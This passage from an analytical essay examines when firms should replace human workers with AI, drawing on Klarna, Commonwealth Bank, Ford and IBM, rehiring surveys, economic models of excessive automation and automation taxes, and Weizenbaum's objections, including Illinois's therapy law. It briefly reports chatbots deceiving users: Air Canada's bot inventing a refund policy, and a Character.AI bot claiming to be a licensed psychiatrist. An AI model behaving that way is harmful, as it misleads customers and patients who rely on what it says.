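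At that stage, Klarna presented the machine as both cheaper and better. But the drop in repeat enquiries could mean either that the assistant solved more problems or that more customers gave up. Gergely Orosz, a technology writer who tested the assistant, found that it recited the company's documents accurately and quickly passed him on to a person. Ivanova reports that he described it as a filter in front of customer support.

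In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had given too much weight to cost and that the result was "lower quality". Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human, and many news outlets declared in headlines that its experiment had failed. But at that point it had recruited two freelance agents in a pilot scheme, and it was still not replacing most employees who left.

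Meanwhile the assistant's workload grew. Siemiatkowski told Big Technology soon after the headlines that it was handling about 1.3 million enquiries a month, previously the work of about 800 people. Observer's *Klarna’s First Public Earnings Report* (2025) reported that by November 2025 it was doing the work of more than 850 people and had saved the company $60 million. In Semafor's *Klarna on the fight for ‘top of wallet’* (2026), an interview published by July, he again put the figure at about 850 and rejected the claim that Klarna had backtracked. He also said the outsourced agents whose work the assistant took over had moved to jobs for other companies.

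These figures all come from Klarna, but they allow a rough estimate of the saving per enquiry. At 1.3 million enquiries a month, $60 million is about $2 an enquiry if it covers the whole period since the launch, or about $4 if it covers one year. If the assistant mishandles one more enquiry in 20 than a person would, the saving disappears once those extra mistakes cost Klarna an average of $40 to $80 each. A wrong answer about whether a payment has gone through will rarely cost that much, but an unfair decision that makes a customer stop using Klarna easily could.

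Klarna's present arrangement fits this arithmetic. After first trying to judge the task mostly on cost, the company has divided it much as the insurer in the example did. The assistant handles simple questions, which Siemiatkowski says it answers better than the agents did, and people handle customers who want a human. He told Semafor that someone who feels a decision is unfair will naturally refuse to accept it from a robot. He also said that Klarna had treated human service mainly as a cost, and that improving it meant recruiting a different kind of agent and paying more.

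### Commonwealth Bank and Ford

Commonwealth Bank of Australia got a more basic number wrong. In July 2025 it announced that it would cut 45 customer service roles after introducing a voice bot that it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. Even if that was true, it is only about nine calls per working day for each role, which seems too few to make all 45 unnecessary. Members of the bank's union said that calls were rising. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains* describes managers offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones.

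The union took the case to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, and the bank reversed the cuts on August 21. According to *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025), the bank admitted that workloads had increased, and its chief executive, Matt Comyn, said it had apologised and would let staff choose between staying and taking voluntary redundancy. The bank also confirmed to Information Age that its decision had been wrong.

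The case shows little about whether the bot gave good answers, because the bank had misjudged how much of the work the bot was doing. Staff exposed the mistake, and in a workplace without a union, customers might have faced longer phone waits for months before managers accepted that the numbers were wrong.

Ford's case is about quality. IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire as 32% of Bosses Rehire Roles* reports that over three years Ford hired, promoted or rehired 350 veteran engineers to fix problems that automated systems could not solve. The group includes people Ford promoted and specialists from its suppliers, though some headlines treated them all as workers whom AI had replaced. Ford's executives do admit that they relied too heavily on automated quality systems. Outlook Business' *Ford Calls Back Its 'Gray Beards' After Betting Too Much on AI* explains that the company had let experienced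 engineers leave without recording what they knew, so its AI tools missed faults that those engineers would have caught.

The veterans now lead mandatory quality reviews, teach younger engineers and help retrain the AI tools. Ford still uses AI, and has added more than 100,000 AI-powered tests of its vehicles' software. In June 2026 Ford came first among mainstream brands in a J.D. Power study of new-car quality, its best result in 16 years. Chief executive Jim Farley said that lower warranty and recall costs were worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

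Ford had a strong reason to correct its mistake, because a carmaker pays for warranty repairs and recalls. Its experience also suggests that comparing people and machines on single tasks overlooks a harm of replacement. The machine's quality depended on knowledge that left with the people, so replacing them made the machine worse and made it harder to go back to using people.

IBM has a similar worry about junior staff. Its internal assistant resolves 94 percent of routine human resources queries and leaves the rest to people. Yet the company plans to triple its entry-level hiring in the United States in 2026, because its head of human resources, Nickle LaMoreaux, fears that there will otherwise be no experienced staff in three to five years. If people learn a job by doing its simplest tasks, the cost of automating those tasks includes training people some other way.

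### Surveys of rehiring

The best-known figure on rehiring, 32 percent, comes from a survey of nearly 2,000 US hiring managers by the American staffing company Robert Half. Reports differ on what it is a percentage of, and the two readings support nearly opposite conclusions about how often replacement fails. IBTimes UK first says that, of the managers who had cut a job because of AI, 32 percent later rehired for the same or a similar one, which would mean that about two-thirds had not reversed their cuts. Later, the same article gives the figure as a share of managers across all industries, and Thubron also reports it as a share of all hiring managers. On that reading, at least 32 percent of managers had made cuts because of AI, and rehiring could be the normal outcome.

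A survey of 275 customer service leaders by the research firm Gartner gives clearer evidence. Gibson (2026), in *AI’s effect on customer service headcount*, reports that 21 percent had reduced their number of human agents because of AI, by an average of 16.7 percent over 18 months. Seven percent of all the leaders had rehired after earlier reductions, and 11 percent planned to. If everyone who had rehired belonged to the 21 percent, a third of the organisations that cut agents because of AI would have at least partly reversed those cuts. But the earlier reductions may have had other causes, so the true share could be lower.

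Neither result shows how many people came back, because a company that cut 100 agents and rehired five counts the same as one that rehired all 100. Layoffs are also only one way to reduce the number of agents. In Gartner's survey, 45 percent of leaders reported a hiring freeze and 39 percent were moving agents to other parts of the business, while 20 percent were using forced reductions. A firm that shrinks by leaving vacancies unfilled has nobody to rehire, so surveys of rehiring are likely to miss much of the lasting replacement of people by machines.

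There is also some evidence of regret. Thubron cites a report by the workforce analytics firm Orgvue in which 39 percent of business leaders had made people redundant because of AI, and 55 percent of those leaders admitted making wrong decisions about the redundancies. A leader could regret choosing the wrong people, or moving too fast, and still believe the machine was cheaper.

### Call centre employment

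Employment in call centres is falling, though it should be recovering if most firms were undoing their replacements. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce data company Revelio Labs, estimates that the number of call centre workers worldwide is 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. Of Revelio's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the latest eight were lower than a year earlier, and the most recent fall is the steepest.

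The decline started in rich countries as AI chatbots spread, but that does not prove that chatbots caused it. Comparing jobs within middle-income countries makes the link more plausible. Before ChatGPT, call centre employment there followed the same trend as other office and administrative work. Since then it has stalled or fallen, while other white-collar work has kept growing. Only 10.8 percent of the call centre workers who change jobs move into better-paid roles such as technical support or software. Half move to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

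Other reporting fits this picture less well. Rogelberg's *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* describes overseas call centre employment as still growing quickly, and quotes the economist Torsten Slok, who thinks AI is fuelling the industry's expansion. Both accounts could be partly right, since some countries can gain work from American companies while the world total shrinks. Even so, a fall of 5.3 percent in nearly three years is small compared with the two-thirds of chats that Klarna handed to its assistant within weeks. Most firms either have found that the machine is not yet cheaper for most of the work or have been slow to use it.

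### Whether the reversals refute the view

The reversals refute a crude version of the view, in which a firm compares wages with the price of software and picks the lower figure, but not a version that also counts the cost of errors. Siemiatkowski came close to admitting the crude mistake when he said Klarna had given too much weight to cost. Commonwealth Bank overestimated how much work its bot had taken over, and Ford underestimated what its automated systems would miss. Both brought people back when the real costs became clear, but neither concluded that a machine must outperform people before it takes over a task.

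This defence could make the view impossible to disprove, if a firm keeping its machine counts as evidence that the machine was cheaper, while a firm rehiring counts only as evidence that it miscalculated. The view can be tested by asking whether firms find and correct all their harmful mistakes, or only the ones that cost the firm money. Ford's mistake led to warranty claims, and Commonwealth Bank's led to overtime and a tribunal case. A mistake that harms only customers may never show up in the firm's accounts, so it can last indefinitely without anyone reporting a reversal.

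Firms can avoid some miscalculations by testing the machine before they cut staff. Gartner's analysts advise them to try AI on a narrow set of cases under real conditions, expand its use only when the results are reliable, and cut staff only after it has proved effective. This costs more at first because the firm pays for both the machine and the staff. But rehiring after cutting staff too early is also expensive, because the firm has to recruit and train people and recover lost knowledge.

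### When customers can punish poor quality

Customers can discipline a firm when they notice its errors and can easily go elsewhere. McDonald's ended a three-year trial of AI ordering at its drive-throughs, during which the system tried to add bacon to an ice cream order and put 260 Chicken McNuggets on one customer's order. Customers can spot such mistakes without expert help, and there is usually another restaurant nearby.

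Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, and the airline had to refund a customer $880 after arguing that it was not responsible for what the bot had said. That customer knew what the bot had promised and pursued the claim. Many errors are much harder to see. If a chatbot wrongly told a customer that no refund was available, the customer would probably believe it and make no claim.

Insurance customers are in an especially weak position because they choose an insurer long before they learn how it handles claims, and they can't take a rejected claim to a competitor. The insurer can even gain from an error. If the machine wrongly refuses a $200 claim, the insurer keeps the $200 unless the customer challenges the decision. The earlier assumption that the firm bears half the cost of an error therefore overstates the insurer's share for wrongful refusals. An insurer that judged its machine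 by its own accounts could mistake these refusals for savings.

Klarna's growth in customers is very weak evidence that its assistant treats them well. Klarna (2026) reported 122 million active consumers in the third quarter, 7 percent more than a year earlier. The number of shops offering Klarna rose by 59 percent over the same period, and the company describes those shops as its main way of gaining customers. People also choose a payment method at the checkout, usually before they have any reason to contact customer service.

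A better measure is how many customers choose the machine when a person is also available. Klarna promises a person to any customer who wants one, which protects customers from some of the assistant's errors and helps the company find them. The measure works only if customers can easily reach a person, because someone who stays with the assistant to avoid an hour's wait has not shown that it is good enough.

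## The view that private profit is too low a bar

A firm could count every error its machine makes, including those that only hurt customers, and still leave society worse off by replacing a worker. It has no reason to consider what the worker does next, or which businesses lose the worker as a customer. In economics, an *externality* is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the decision-maker. People who think private profit is too low a bar argue that automation has large externalities, which are most likely to outweigh the firm's gain when the machine is barely cheaper than the person.

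Self-checkout is the usual example. Part of the shop's saving comes from customers, who scan and bag their own groceries. Suppose a cashier costs the shop $1 per customer and a kiosk costs 60 cents, but the kiosk takes up three more minutes of the customer's time. If customers value their time at $15 an hour, those minutes are worth 75 cents to them. The shop saves 40 cents, but the shop and the customer together lose 35 cents. In Brown's article, Acemoglu predicts that in 10 or 15 years kiosks will read a whole trolley without any scanning, and then the same replacement would be efficient.

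### So-so automation

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, explain when automation reduces the demand for labour. An industry's total wages equal the value it adds multiplied by workers' share of that value. The displacement effect lowers that share, while the productivity effect raises the value added.

Suppose an industry adds $100 million of value and pays $60 million of it in wages. If automation cuts the workers' share from 60 to 54 percent, total wages recover only if the value added grows by 11 percent. A machine that is far cheaper than the workers might bring that much growth, but one that is barely cheaper would bring little. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore argue that so-so machines threaten jobs and wages more than brilliant ones do.

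Whether a machine is so-so depends partly on the wage it saves. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest this may be why automation seems to have had better effects in Germany, Japan and South Korea, where ageing has made production workers scarce, than in the United States.

Firms that automate often take on more staff, but Restrepo warns that total employment may not rise as a result. A firm that cuts its costs wins sales from its competitors, which may then need fewer people.

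A better objection is that technology also creates work, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the *reinstatement effect*. They estimate that in the United States from 1947 to 1987, displacement by automation reduced the demand for labour by 0.48 percent a year and new tasks raised it by 0.47 percent. From 1987 to 2017, the figures were 0.70 and 0.35 percent. Their method counts any fall in labour's share of an industry's income as displacement if the prices of labour and capital don't explain it, so it could count the effects of firms' growing market power as automation. Still, the two periods show that new tasks can keep pace with automation for decades, but don't always. New tasks are also a weak defence of any particular replacement, because they often come from a different technology than the one that removed the old work, and programming jobs, for example, would have grown without self-checkout.

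The argument so far is about wages. It doesn't show that profitable automation can lower total output, and in the standard model it can't. If a machine does a $20-an-hour job for $19 in a competitive labour market, the worker it frees will produce $20 an hour elsewhere, so output rises by $1. Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia (2026), in *Immiserizing Automation*, point out that even so-so automation always raises output in models of this sort. For output to fall, at least one of the model's assumptions has to fail, and economists have proposed several candidates.

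### Workers who earn more than the going rate

The wage may overstate what the worker would produce elsewhere. Some people earn more than they could in any other job, because a union won them higher pay, a licence keeps competitors out, or the employer pays extra to get more effort. Economists call the excess a *rent*. Extra pay for danger or scarce skills is not a rent.

Suppose a job pays $27 an hour to someone who would earn and produce $20 an hour elsewhere, and a machine can do the job for $24. The firm saves $3 an hour by switching, and the worker loses $7. Society spends $24 on the machine to free a worker who produces $20 elsewhere, so output falls by $4. If the job had paid $20, the firm would have kept the worker.

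In *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) argue that this happened on a large scale in the United States between 1980 and 2016. Of the tasks it can automate, a firm saves most on those where it pays rents, so automation tends to remove the better-paid jobs available to workers of a given kind. Within the groups most exposed to automation, wages fell most between the 70th and 95th percentiles. Exposed workers also moved out of jobs that showed signs of paying rents, such as low quit rates and unusually high pay for similar people. On average, the jobs they lost had paid about 35 percent more than the workers could get elsewhere, as in the example.

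The cost savings from automation would have raised American productivity by 3 percent over those 36 years. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that the loss of high-rent jobs cancelled 60 to 90 percent of this, leaving a gain of between 0.3 and 1.3 percent. They also attribute 52 percent of the rise in wage inequality between groups to automation, including 10 percentage points from lost rents. Dizikes (2026) reports in *Study* that Acemoglu thinks many managers might be happy to lose 1 percent of productivity if profits went up.

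The model's weak point is that it holds the wage premium fixed. If the worker in the example would accept $23 to keep the job, the firm would have no reason to buy the machine, and output would not fall. Acemoglu and Restrepo reply that their result holds as long as pay doesn't adjust fully, and that the movement of workers out of high-rent jobs suggests it doesn't. That is convincing for pay set by a national union contract, but less so for a small firm where the owner and the worker can negotiate directly. Rents are also hard to measure, because high pay can reflect skills that no survey records. Even on these estimates, automation raised output overall, so the finding counts against only some profitable replacements.

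### Lost customers

Workers are also customers. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) model an industry in which every firm can see that layoffs will reduce spending on its products, and show that the firms still automate more than is good for them.

The industry has N identical firms. A person does a task for a wage w and a machine does it for c, so automating a task saves s = w − c. Workers spend a share λ of their income on the industry's products. A displaced worker recovers a share η of the lost wage, from a new job or from benefits, so each displacement reduces the industry's sales by

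ℓ = λ(1 − η)w.

Each further task is harder to automate than the last. Once a firm has automated a share α of its tasks, integrating the next one costs kα, where k is the rate at which this cost rises with α.

The firms split the industry's sales equally. A firm that automates one more task therefore saves s and pays kα, but suffers only ℓ/N of the lost sales, because the rest falls on its competitors. It keeps automating until s − ℓ/N − kα = 0, which gives

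α = (s − ℓ/N)/k.

If the firms chose together to make their joint profit as large as possible, they would count the whole of ℓ and stop earlier, at

α = (s − ℓ)/k.

The difference between the share of tasks each competing firm automates and the share that maximizes joint profit is ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k. If w = 1, c = 0.3, λ = 0.5, η = 0.3 and k = 1, the saving s is 0.7 and the lost sales ℓ are 0.35. Ten competing firms then each automate 66.5 percent of their tasks, although their joint profit is highest at 35 percent.

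The next table gives the change in one firm's profit, as a percentage of its original wage bill, relative to when no firm in the industry automates.

| | Other nine automate 35% | Other nine automate 66.5% |
|---|---|---|
| This firm automates 35% | +6.1 | −3.8 |
| This firm automates 66.5% | +11.1 | +1.2 |

Whatever the others do, each of the ten firms earns more by automating 66.5 percent than 35 percent. When all ten do so, they lose four-fifths of the profit they could have made at 35 percent. Workers' total income also falls to about 53 percent of its original level instead of 76 percent. The 35 percent benchmark doesn't count that income, or any political influence that people lose along with their jobs, so someone who cared about either would want even less automation.

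Competition makes the problem worse. A monopolist stops automating at 35 percent because it bears all the lost sales itself. With very many firms, each automates 70 percent, and in this example the entire profit gain disappears.

Better AI widens the gap if "better" means that a machine produces more per task than a person. Each firm then automates more, expecting to take sales from its competitors, but they all do the same and none gains market share. Total spending on the industry's products depends on people's incomes, so the extra output only lowers the price and doesn't change the level of automation that maximises joint profit. Machines that are merely cheaper don't widen the gap. If c fell from 0.3 to 0.1, the competing firms would automate 86.5 percent of tasks and the joint optimum would rise to 55 percent, leaving the same gap of 31.5 points. A rule that machines must outperform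 people would therefore not solve this problem, and in the model the machines that pass it make it worse.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider several objections to their own argument. One is that wages would fall as people lost their jobs, making machines less attractive. At a wage of 0.8 instead of 1, the gap in the example shrinks from 31.5 to 25.2 points, but each firm still ignores nine-tenths of the sales it destroys. Another objection is that the owners of the firms will spend their profits. The basic model makes the extreme assumption that they spend nothing on the industry's products. But if the owners spent half their income there, as the workers do, the firms would still automate 63.6 percent.

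New jobs matter much more. If displaced workers recovered 90 percent of their wages instead of 30 percent, the gap would be only 4.5 points. If they moved to better-paid work, so that η was above 1, each firm would ignore most of the sales it created, and the industry would automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this is unlikely because people who lost their jobs in the past suffered large and lasting losses of earnings.

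The gains to consumers are a more serious difficulty. In the basic model, firms make as many goods as before and sell them for less, so buyers gain the revenue that firms lose. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call the result a deadweight loss, meaning a loss that is nobody's gain, but they count only profits and wages, measured in money. When discussing more productive AI, they accept that this measure understates what people can buy.

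Counting the buyers doesn't justify the firms' decision in the example, however. A machine costs 0.3 per task, and the person it displaces earns at most 0.3 elsewhere. If earnings reflect what people produce, society gains nothing from even the first replacement and loses the integration cost. The harm comes from people being out of work or in much worse work, while the lost sales are mostly a transfer, so η is the parameter most worth debating.

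The model also has no central bank, which would normally respond to a general fall in spending by cutting interest rates. There is little sign yet of the collapse in spending that the model describes. Fortune (2026) reported in January that the research firm Oxford Economics did not think AI was replacing workers on a major scale, because output per worker would then be growing faster, and generally it wasn't. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call their result a vulnerability, not a current crisis. They suggest looking for falling profits alongside mass layoffs in industries with many competing firms, such as customer support, since cost-cutting technology should normally raise profits.

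### Jobs that teach people other jobs

IBM's fear of running out of experienced staff may apply to a whole economy. In the model that Asriyan and colleagues use, young people can either enter a career in which they do junior tasks for low pay and later senior tasks for high pay, or take work in which experience makes no difference. When machines take over junior tasks, junior pay falls to the cost of the machine. Senior pay rises because senior staff have cheaper help. If the machine is only just cheaper than a junior, senior pay rises by as much as junior pay falls.

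Someone who will be a junior and then a senior earns the same total after this change, but more of it comes later. Suppose the career pays $60,000 a year in the first half of a working life and $120,000 in the second, while the other work pays $84,000 throughout. Someone who values a dollar in the second half at two-thirds of a dollar in the first is indifferent, since adding one year from each half makes both options worth $140,000. Automation then changes the career's pay to $54,000 and $126,000. The average is still $90,000 a year, but the career is now worth only $138,000, so this person takes the other work and produces $84,000 a year instead of $90,000. The machine saves almost nothing to offset that loss, so output falls.

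Asriyan and colleagues prove that this always happens in their model when the saving is small enough. They call such automation *immiserizing*, meaning that a technical improvement lowers long-run output. A large enough saving outweighs the effect. Automating senior tasks instead shifts pay towards the start of a career, which draws people in, so even a small saving raises output.

A government that judged the machines by their early results would conclude that they were a success and miss the damage. Output rises at first, because the economy still has all the senior staff who trained under the old system, and falls only when a smaller generation replaces them.

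Yet the outcome is *Pareto efficient*, meaning that no change could make anyone better off without making someone else worse off. People who are already senior when the machines arrive get the higher senior pay without ever having had the lower junior pay, and any policy that prevented the fall in output would hurt at least some workers. This is a low standard, since an economy can meet it and still treat later generations badly. Still, it means that a government that intervened would have to favor some generations over others, whereas in the layoff model firms and workers could both gain from restraint.

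Asriyan and colleagues take their evidence from industrial robots in the United States, which they estimate could do 21 percent of junior tasks but only 6 percent of senior ones. They fit their model to the economy of 1980 and treat the alternative to a career as leaving the labour force. In the model, if robots cut the cost of the tasks they do by 30 percent, an earlier estimate by Acemoglu and Restrepo, total output including work at home rises by about 2.6 percent. Without the effect on careers, it would have risen by 3.5 percent. So robots don't seem to have made the country poorer, but on this estimate the effect on careers removed about a quarter of the possible gain.

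The model also predicts that the share of people outside the labour force rises by 4.5 percentage points. This is close to the 4.6-point rise among men aged 20 to 59, from 10.4 percent in 1980 to 15.0 percent in 2019. But Asriyan and colleagues accept that other forces probably also pushed men out of work, and if so, the model overstates the effect of robots.

They also compared industries, using census data from 1970 to 2020. Employment fell further where robots threatened mainly younger workers' tasks. With total exposure to robots held constant, an industry whose exposure was one standard deviation more tilted towards junior tasks lost about 10 percent more of its employment after 1980. Its workforce also got older, and pay rose more steeply over a career. These results fit the theory, but they also fit a simpler explanation, in which robots replaced young workers and firms hired fewer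 of them. The comparison doesn't show that young people turned away from these careers because the pay came too late, or measure whether output fell.

The evidence on AI is even thinner. Researchers have tracked employment by age group in customer service and software development since ChatGPT launched in November 2022. But SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University, finds the timing of the changes in employment surprising, because AI could do very little in 2022. It suggests that rising interest rates, over-hiring during the pandemic and remote work may have played a part.

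### Workers who cannot borrow

People who lose their jobs to a machine often earn very little for a while, and then their pay partly recovers. Most can't borrow against their future pay to spread the loss over many years, so a dollar in the first year is worth far more to them than a dollar in the tenth. A firm deciding how fast to automate discounts future profits at the market interest rate, which ignores this difference. Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, show that firms therefore automate too much while displaced workers are looking for new work.

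Beraja and Zorzi conclude that a government should slow automation down even if it cares nothing about equality. In their estimate for the United States, the best policy is a tax on automation that starts at about 5 percent, rises to 7 percent over a decade and fades to roughly nothing by year 25. With the tax, the economy takes 22 years instead of 16 to get halfway through the transition. People in automated occupations gain the equivalent of 0.80 percent more consumption, while other workers lose 0.19 percent and new generations lose 0.08 percent.

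The case for this tax depends on the government being unable to fix the borrowing problem directly. If it could lend to displaced workers or insure them fully, they would get through the bad years without any delay to automation. Beraja and Zorzi calculate that matching the benefit of the tax with wage supplements would cost about $20,000 for the average affected worker, far more in total than the United States spends on its existing scheme for workers who lose their jobs to foreign trade. The argument therefore rests on what governments are willing to pay for, and a country with generous unemployment insurance has less reason to slow automation.

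### Taxing automation

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas favour a permanent version of the tax, or at least one that lasts as long as displaced workers lose income. In their model, automating a task destroys ℓ in sales, and the firm that automates it already bears ℓ/N, so the tax on each automated task should equal the rest, ℓ(1 − 1/N). In the example, the tax is 31.5 percent of a worker's wage and brings all ten firms down to 35 percent automation. If machines produce more per task than people do, the tax has to be higher.

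Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that the popular alternatives fail because they don't change what a firm gains by automating one more task. A universal basic income goes to everyone whether or not the firm automates. A tax on profits takes the same share of a firm's profit at every level of automation, so the most profitable level stays the same. The firms could agree to hold back, but each would gain by breaking the agreement, and if only five of the ten joined, those five would still automate 52.5 percent. Retraining helps because it raises η. They would spend the revenue from their automation tax on it, so that the tax could shrink as people found good work more quickly.

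Such a tax would be hard to collect because the government would have to know how many tasks each firm had automated. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think payroll and purchasing records could provide a rough estimate, but a new company that uses machines from the start has no former employees to count, even if it puts an older competitor's staff out of work. They also concede that a country acting alone could drive automation abroad, and might need an import charge like those proposed for carbon.

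Taxing the right automation would be harder still. A flat tax per task would stop so-so automation, the replacements that save firms the least, but a firm's saving can be a poor guide to the social gain. In the earlier example, a machine saved the firm $3 an hour only because the worker earned a rent, and output fell by $4. Suppose another machine costs $18 an hour and replaces someone who earns $20 and could earn the same elsewhere. It saves the firm $2 and raises output by $2. A tax of $2.50 an hour would stop this machine but not the harmful one.

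The theories also imply different taxes. If the danger is a shortage of experienced people, the tax should fall on machines that do junior work and save little, and taxing machines that do senior work would worsen the shortage. If the danger is that displaced workers can't borrow, the tax should fade as they find new jobs. If automation leads people to better-paid work, the tax in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's formula becomes a subsidy. No government knows which of these conditions holds in each industry, and the firms that know something about it have an incentive to give the answer that lowers their tax.

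A more modest step is to stop favouring machines. Beraja and Zorzi note that the American tax system encourages automation, and Acemoglu complains in Brown's article that an employer pays fringe benefits for people but not for machines. Some governments have moved the other way. South Korea has reduced its tax credits for investment in automation, Nevada has put an excise tax on driverless vehicles, and the parliament of the Swiss canton of Geneva has proposed a tax on automated tills. Removing a tax advantage doesn't require anyone to estimate lost spending or count automated tasks. It would mainly affect cases where a machine and a worker cost so nearly the same that the firm chooses the machine because of the tax advantage. In those cases, the firm's profit is the weakest evidence that society gains.

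## The view that some tasks should stay human however well machines do them

According to the views discussed so far, a machine may take over any task once it meets some condition on its errors, its cost or its effects on other people. The fourth view is that certain tasks should stay human even if a machine meets every such condition. An objection to a machine is *performance-based* if it would end once the machine did the task well enough, and *principle-based* if it would remain however well the machine did it. The fear that a robot surgeon will slip is performance-based. A person who would not let a machine sentence a thief, even if its sentences were always fair, has a principle-based objection.

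### Weizenbaum's judge and psychiatrist

The best-known statement of the view is *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), by Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Ten years earlier he had published ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations. *The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023) describes its most famous script, which imitated a psychotherapist who lets the patient do most of the talking. The program looked for keywords and built a reply around them, so a remark about "everybody" might get the answer "Who in particular are you thinking of". Weizenbaum was startled by how quickly people became emotionally involved with such a simple program.

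In *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), Weizenbaum repeated that he could see no limit to how intelligent a computer might become. But he thought its intelligence would always be alien to ours in some human affairs, because a computer learns from a different kind of life. His examples were the judge and the psychiatrist. In a passage that Berry (2024) quotes in *Judging Computation*, Weizenbaum accepts that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, some of them correct, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He therefore thought computers should not be given such tasks.

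The same passage ends with a weaker claim, that because nobody knows how to make computers wise, "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom". The word "now" implies that this objection would no longer apply if computers became wise. But Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025) quotes Weizenbaum's view elsewhere that some acts of thought "ought to be attempted only by humans", however intelligent machines become.

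Weizenbaum's critics mostly attacked his claim that computers are alien. Benjamin Kuipers of MIT's AI laboratory accepted the claim, but argued in *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book* (1976) that it made computers unsuitable as judges or psychiatrists for technical reasons, not moral ones, because those jobs require sharing a culture with the people they deal with. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, doubted that computers were so different from people. He pointed out in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate* (1976) that people who can neither see nor hear still develop a view of the world much like everyone else's. Today's language models seem less alien still because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing, although they lack human experiences such as facing prison.

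If the only objection is that machines lack wisdom, it would not apply to a wise machine. An objection on principle needs a reason that would still apply to a machine that judged as well as the best human judge.

### When the relationship is part of the service

Some services consist partly of one person attending to another. A lonely widower values a visit because somebody chose to come, and a machine that produces the same conversation has not visited him. A Catholic who goes to confession wants absolution from a priest, which an app cannot give, however good its advice. In these cases the machine does a different task, so comparing results is beside the point. *The wrong question about AI* applies this to chatbots that keep elderly people company. It concedes that a chatbot may be better than nothing, but argues that the answer to loneliness should be care workers and community programmes.

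The argument is weaker when people mainly want a result. A patient with panic attacks wants them to stop, and if a machine stopped them, the patient might not mind that nobody had been listening. Some people prefer a machine. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) mentions users of Woebot, a therapy chatbot, who found it easier to talk to because they did not feel judged. If some patients value their relationship with a human therapist, that is a reason to keep human therapists available, but not to forbid other patients from using a machine.

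Weizenbaum would have rejected both points. He noted that lobotomy also "cures" some mental disorders, but does the patient terrible harm. He feared that patients treated by a machine would come to see themselves as objects, and that this view of human beings would damage the whole culture. The damage would then also affect people who had not chosen the machine.

McCarthy replied that lobotomy is no cure, since it destroys essential parts of the personality. He considered work on a computer therapist premature, but asked what would be immoral about one that had passed the usual medical tests for efficacy and side effects. Such tests could detect the harm to patients, as long as researchers asked patients how they saw themselves, but they would miss a slow change in the culture because there would be no unaffected culture to compare it with. This part of Weizenbaum's objection is therefore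 very hard to confirm or refute, and it seems a weak reason to deny treatment to someone who wants it.

### The Illinois therapy law

In August 2025 Illinois reserved therapy for humans through the *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy or offer it to the public. They may use AI for scheduling, billing and record-keeping, but the patient must consent in writing before it records or transcribes a session. They may not let it communicate therapeutically with patients, make therapeutic decisions on its own or detect emotions, and they must review and approve any treatment plan it drafts. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

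The act's stated purpose is to protect people from unqualified providers, including unregulated AI systems. The state's licensing department also cites protecting therapists' jobs in IDFPR's *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025). Neither aim is Weizenbaum's principle. A machine could in theory be shown to be qualified, but the act provides no way to do this because only an individual can hold a licence. The rule therefore applies however well a machine performs, even though Illinois adopted it mainly out of concern about how well providers perform.

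The rule also leaves a large gap because it exempts self-help materials that do not claim to be therapy, and around half of American adults use chatbots, according to Sheppard's *AI In Psychotherapy* (2026), a law firm's survey of the rules. Particle.news' *Illinois Launches Complaint-Based Enforcement of AI Therapy Ban* reports that Ash, an AI therapy service, has blocked users in Illinois. Those users can presumably still use a general-purpose chatbot, so the law may be moving some of them from a product designed for therapy to one that is not.

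*Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) reports that the act was still in force in November 2026 and that Illinois had kept regulating AI despite President Trump's warning to the states. Sheppard's survey finds little agreement elsewhere. Maine, Rhode Island and Vermont also require a qualified professional to provide therapy. Nevada bans therapy chatbots and generally limits therapists' use of AI to administration, while Utah permits the chatbots if they disclose that they are AI. On September 30 California's governor vetoed a similar ban as too broad, objecting that clinicians would have to approve even routine screening decisions. The bill's author plans to reintroduce it.

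A state can forbid machines to deceive people about what they are and still allow honest ones to do the task. In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued the company behind Character.AI, a platform for chatting with invented characters, under the state's ordinary medical licensing law. Mondaq's *Character Flaw* describes a chatbot called Emilie that told investigators it was a licensed psychiatrist and gave them an invalid licence number.

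### Someone to answer for the decision

Weizenbaum had another worry, which applies more to judges than to therapists. In 1972 he wrote that when a computer makes a decision, no human is responsible for it any longer, which leaves no basis for challenging it. On this argument, someone who loses their liberty or income is entitled to a decision by a person who considered the case, can explain the ruling and will take the blame if it was wrong, even if a machine would be just as accurate.

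However, judges are less answerable than the argument implies. In the United States, people generally cannot sue a judge over a ruling. The usual remedy is an appeal, and a higher court could overturn a machine's ruling just as easily. Organisations can also answer for their machines, as Air Canada had to when its chatbot invented a refund policy. But when a machine decides a case, the organisation running it cannot produce a person who weighed that case. Solove and Matsumi (2023) argue in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations, so the flaws of human decision-makers are not enough to justify replacing them.

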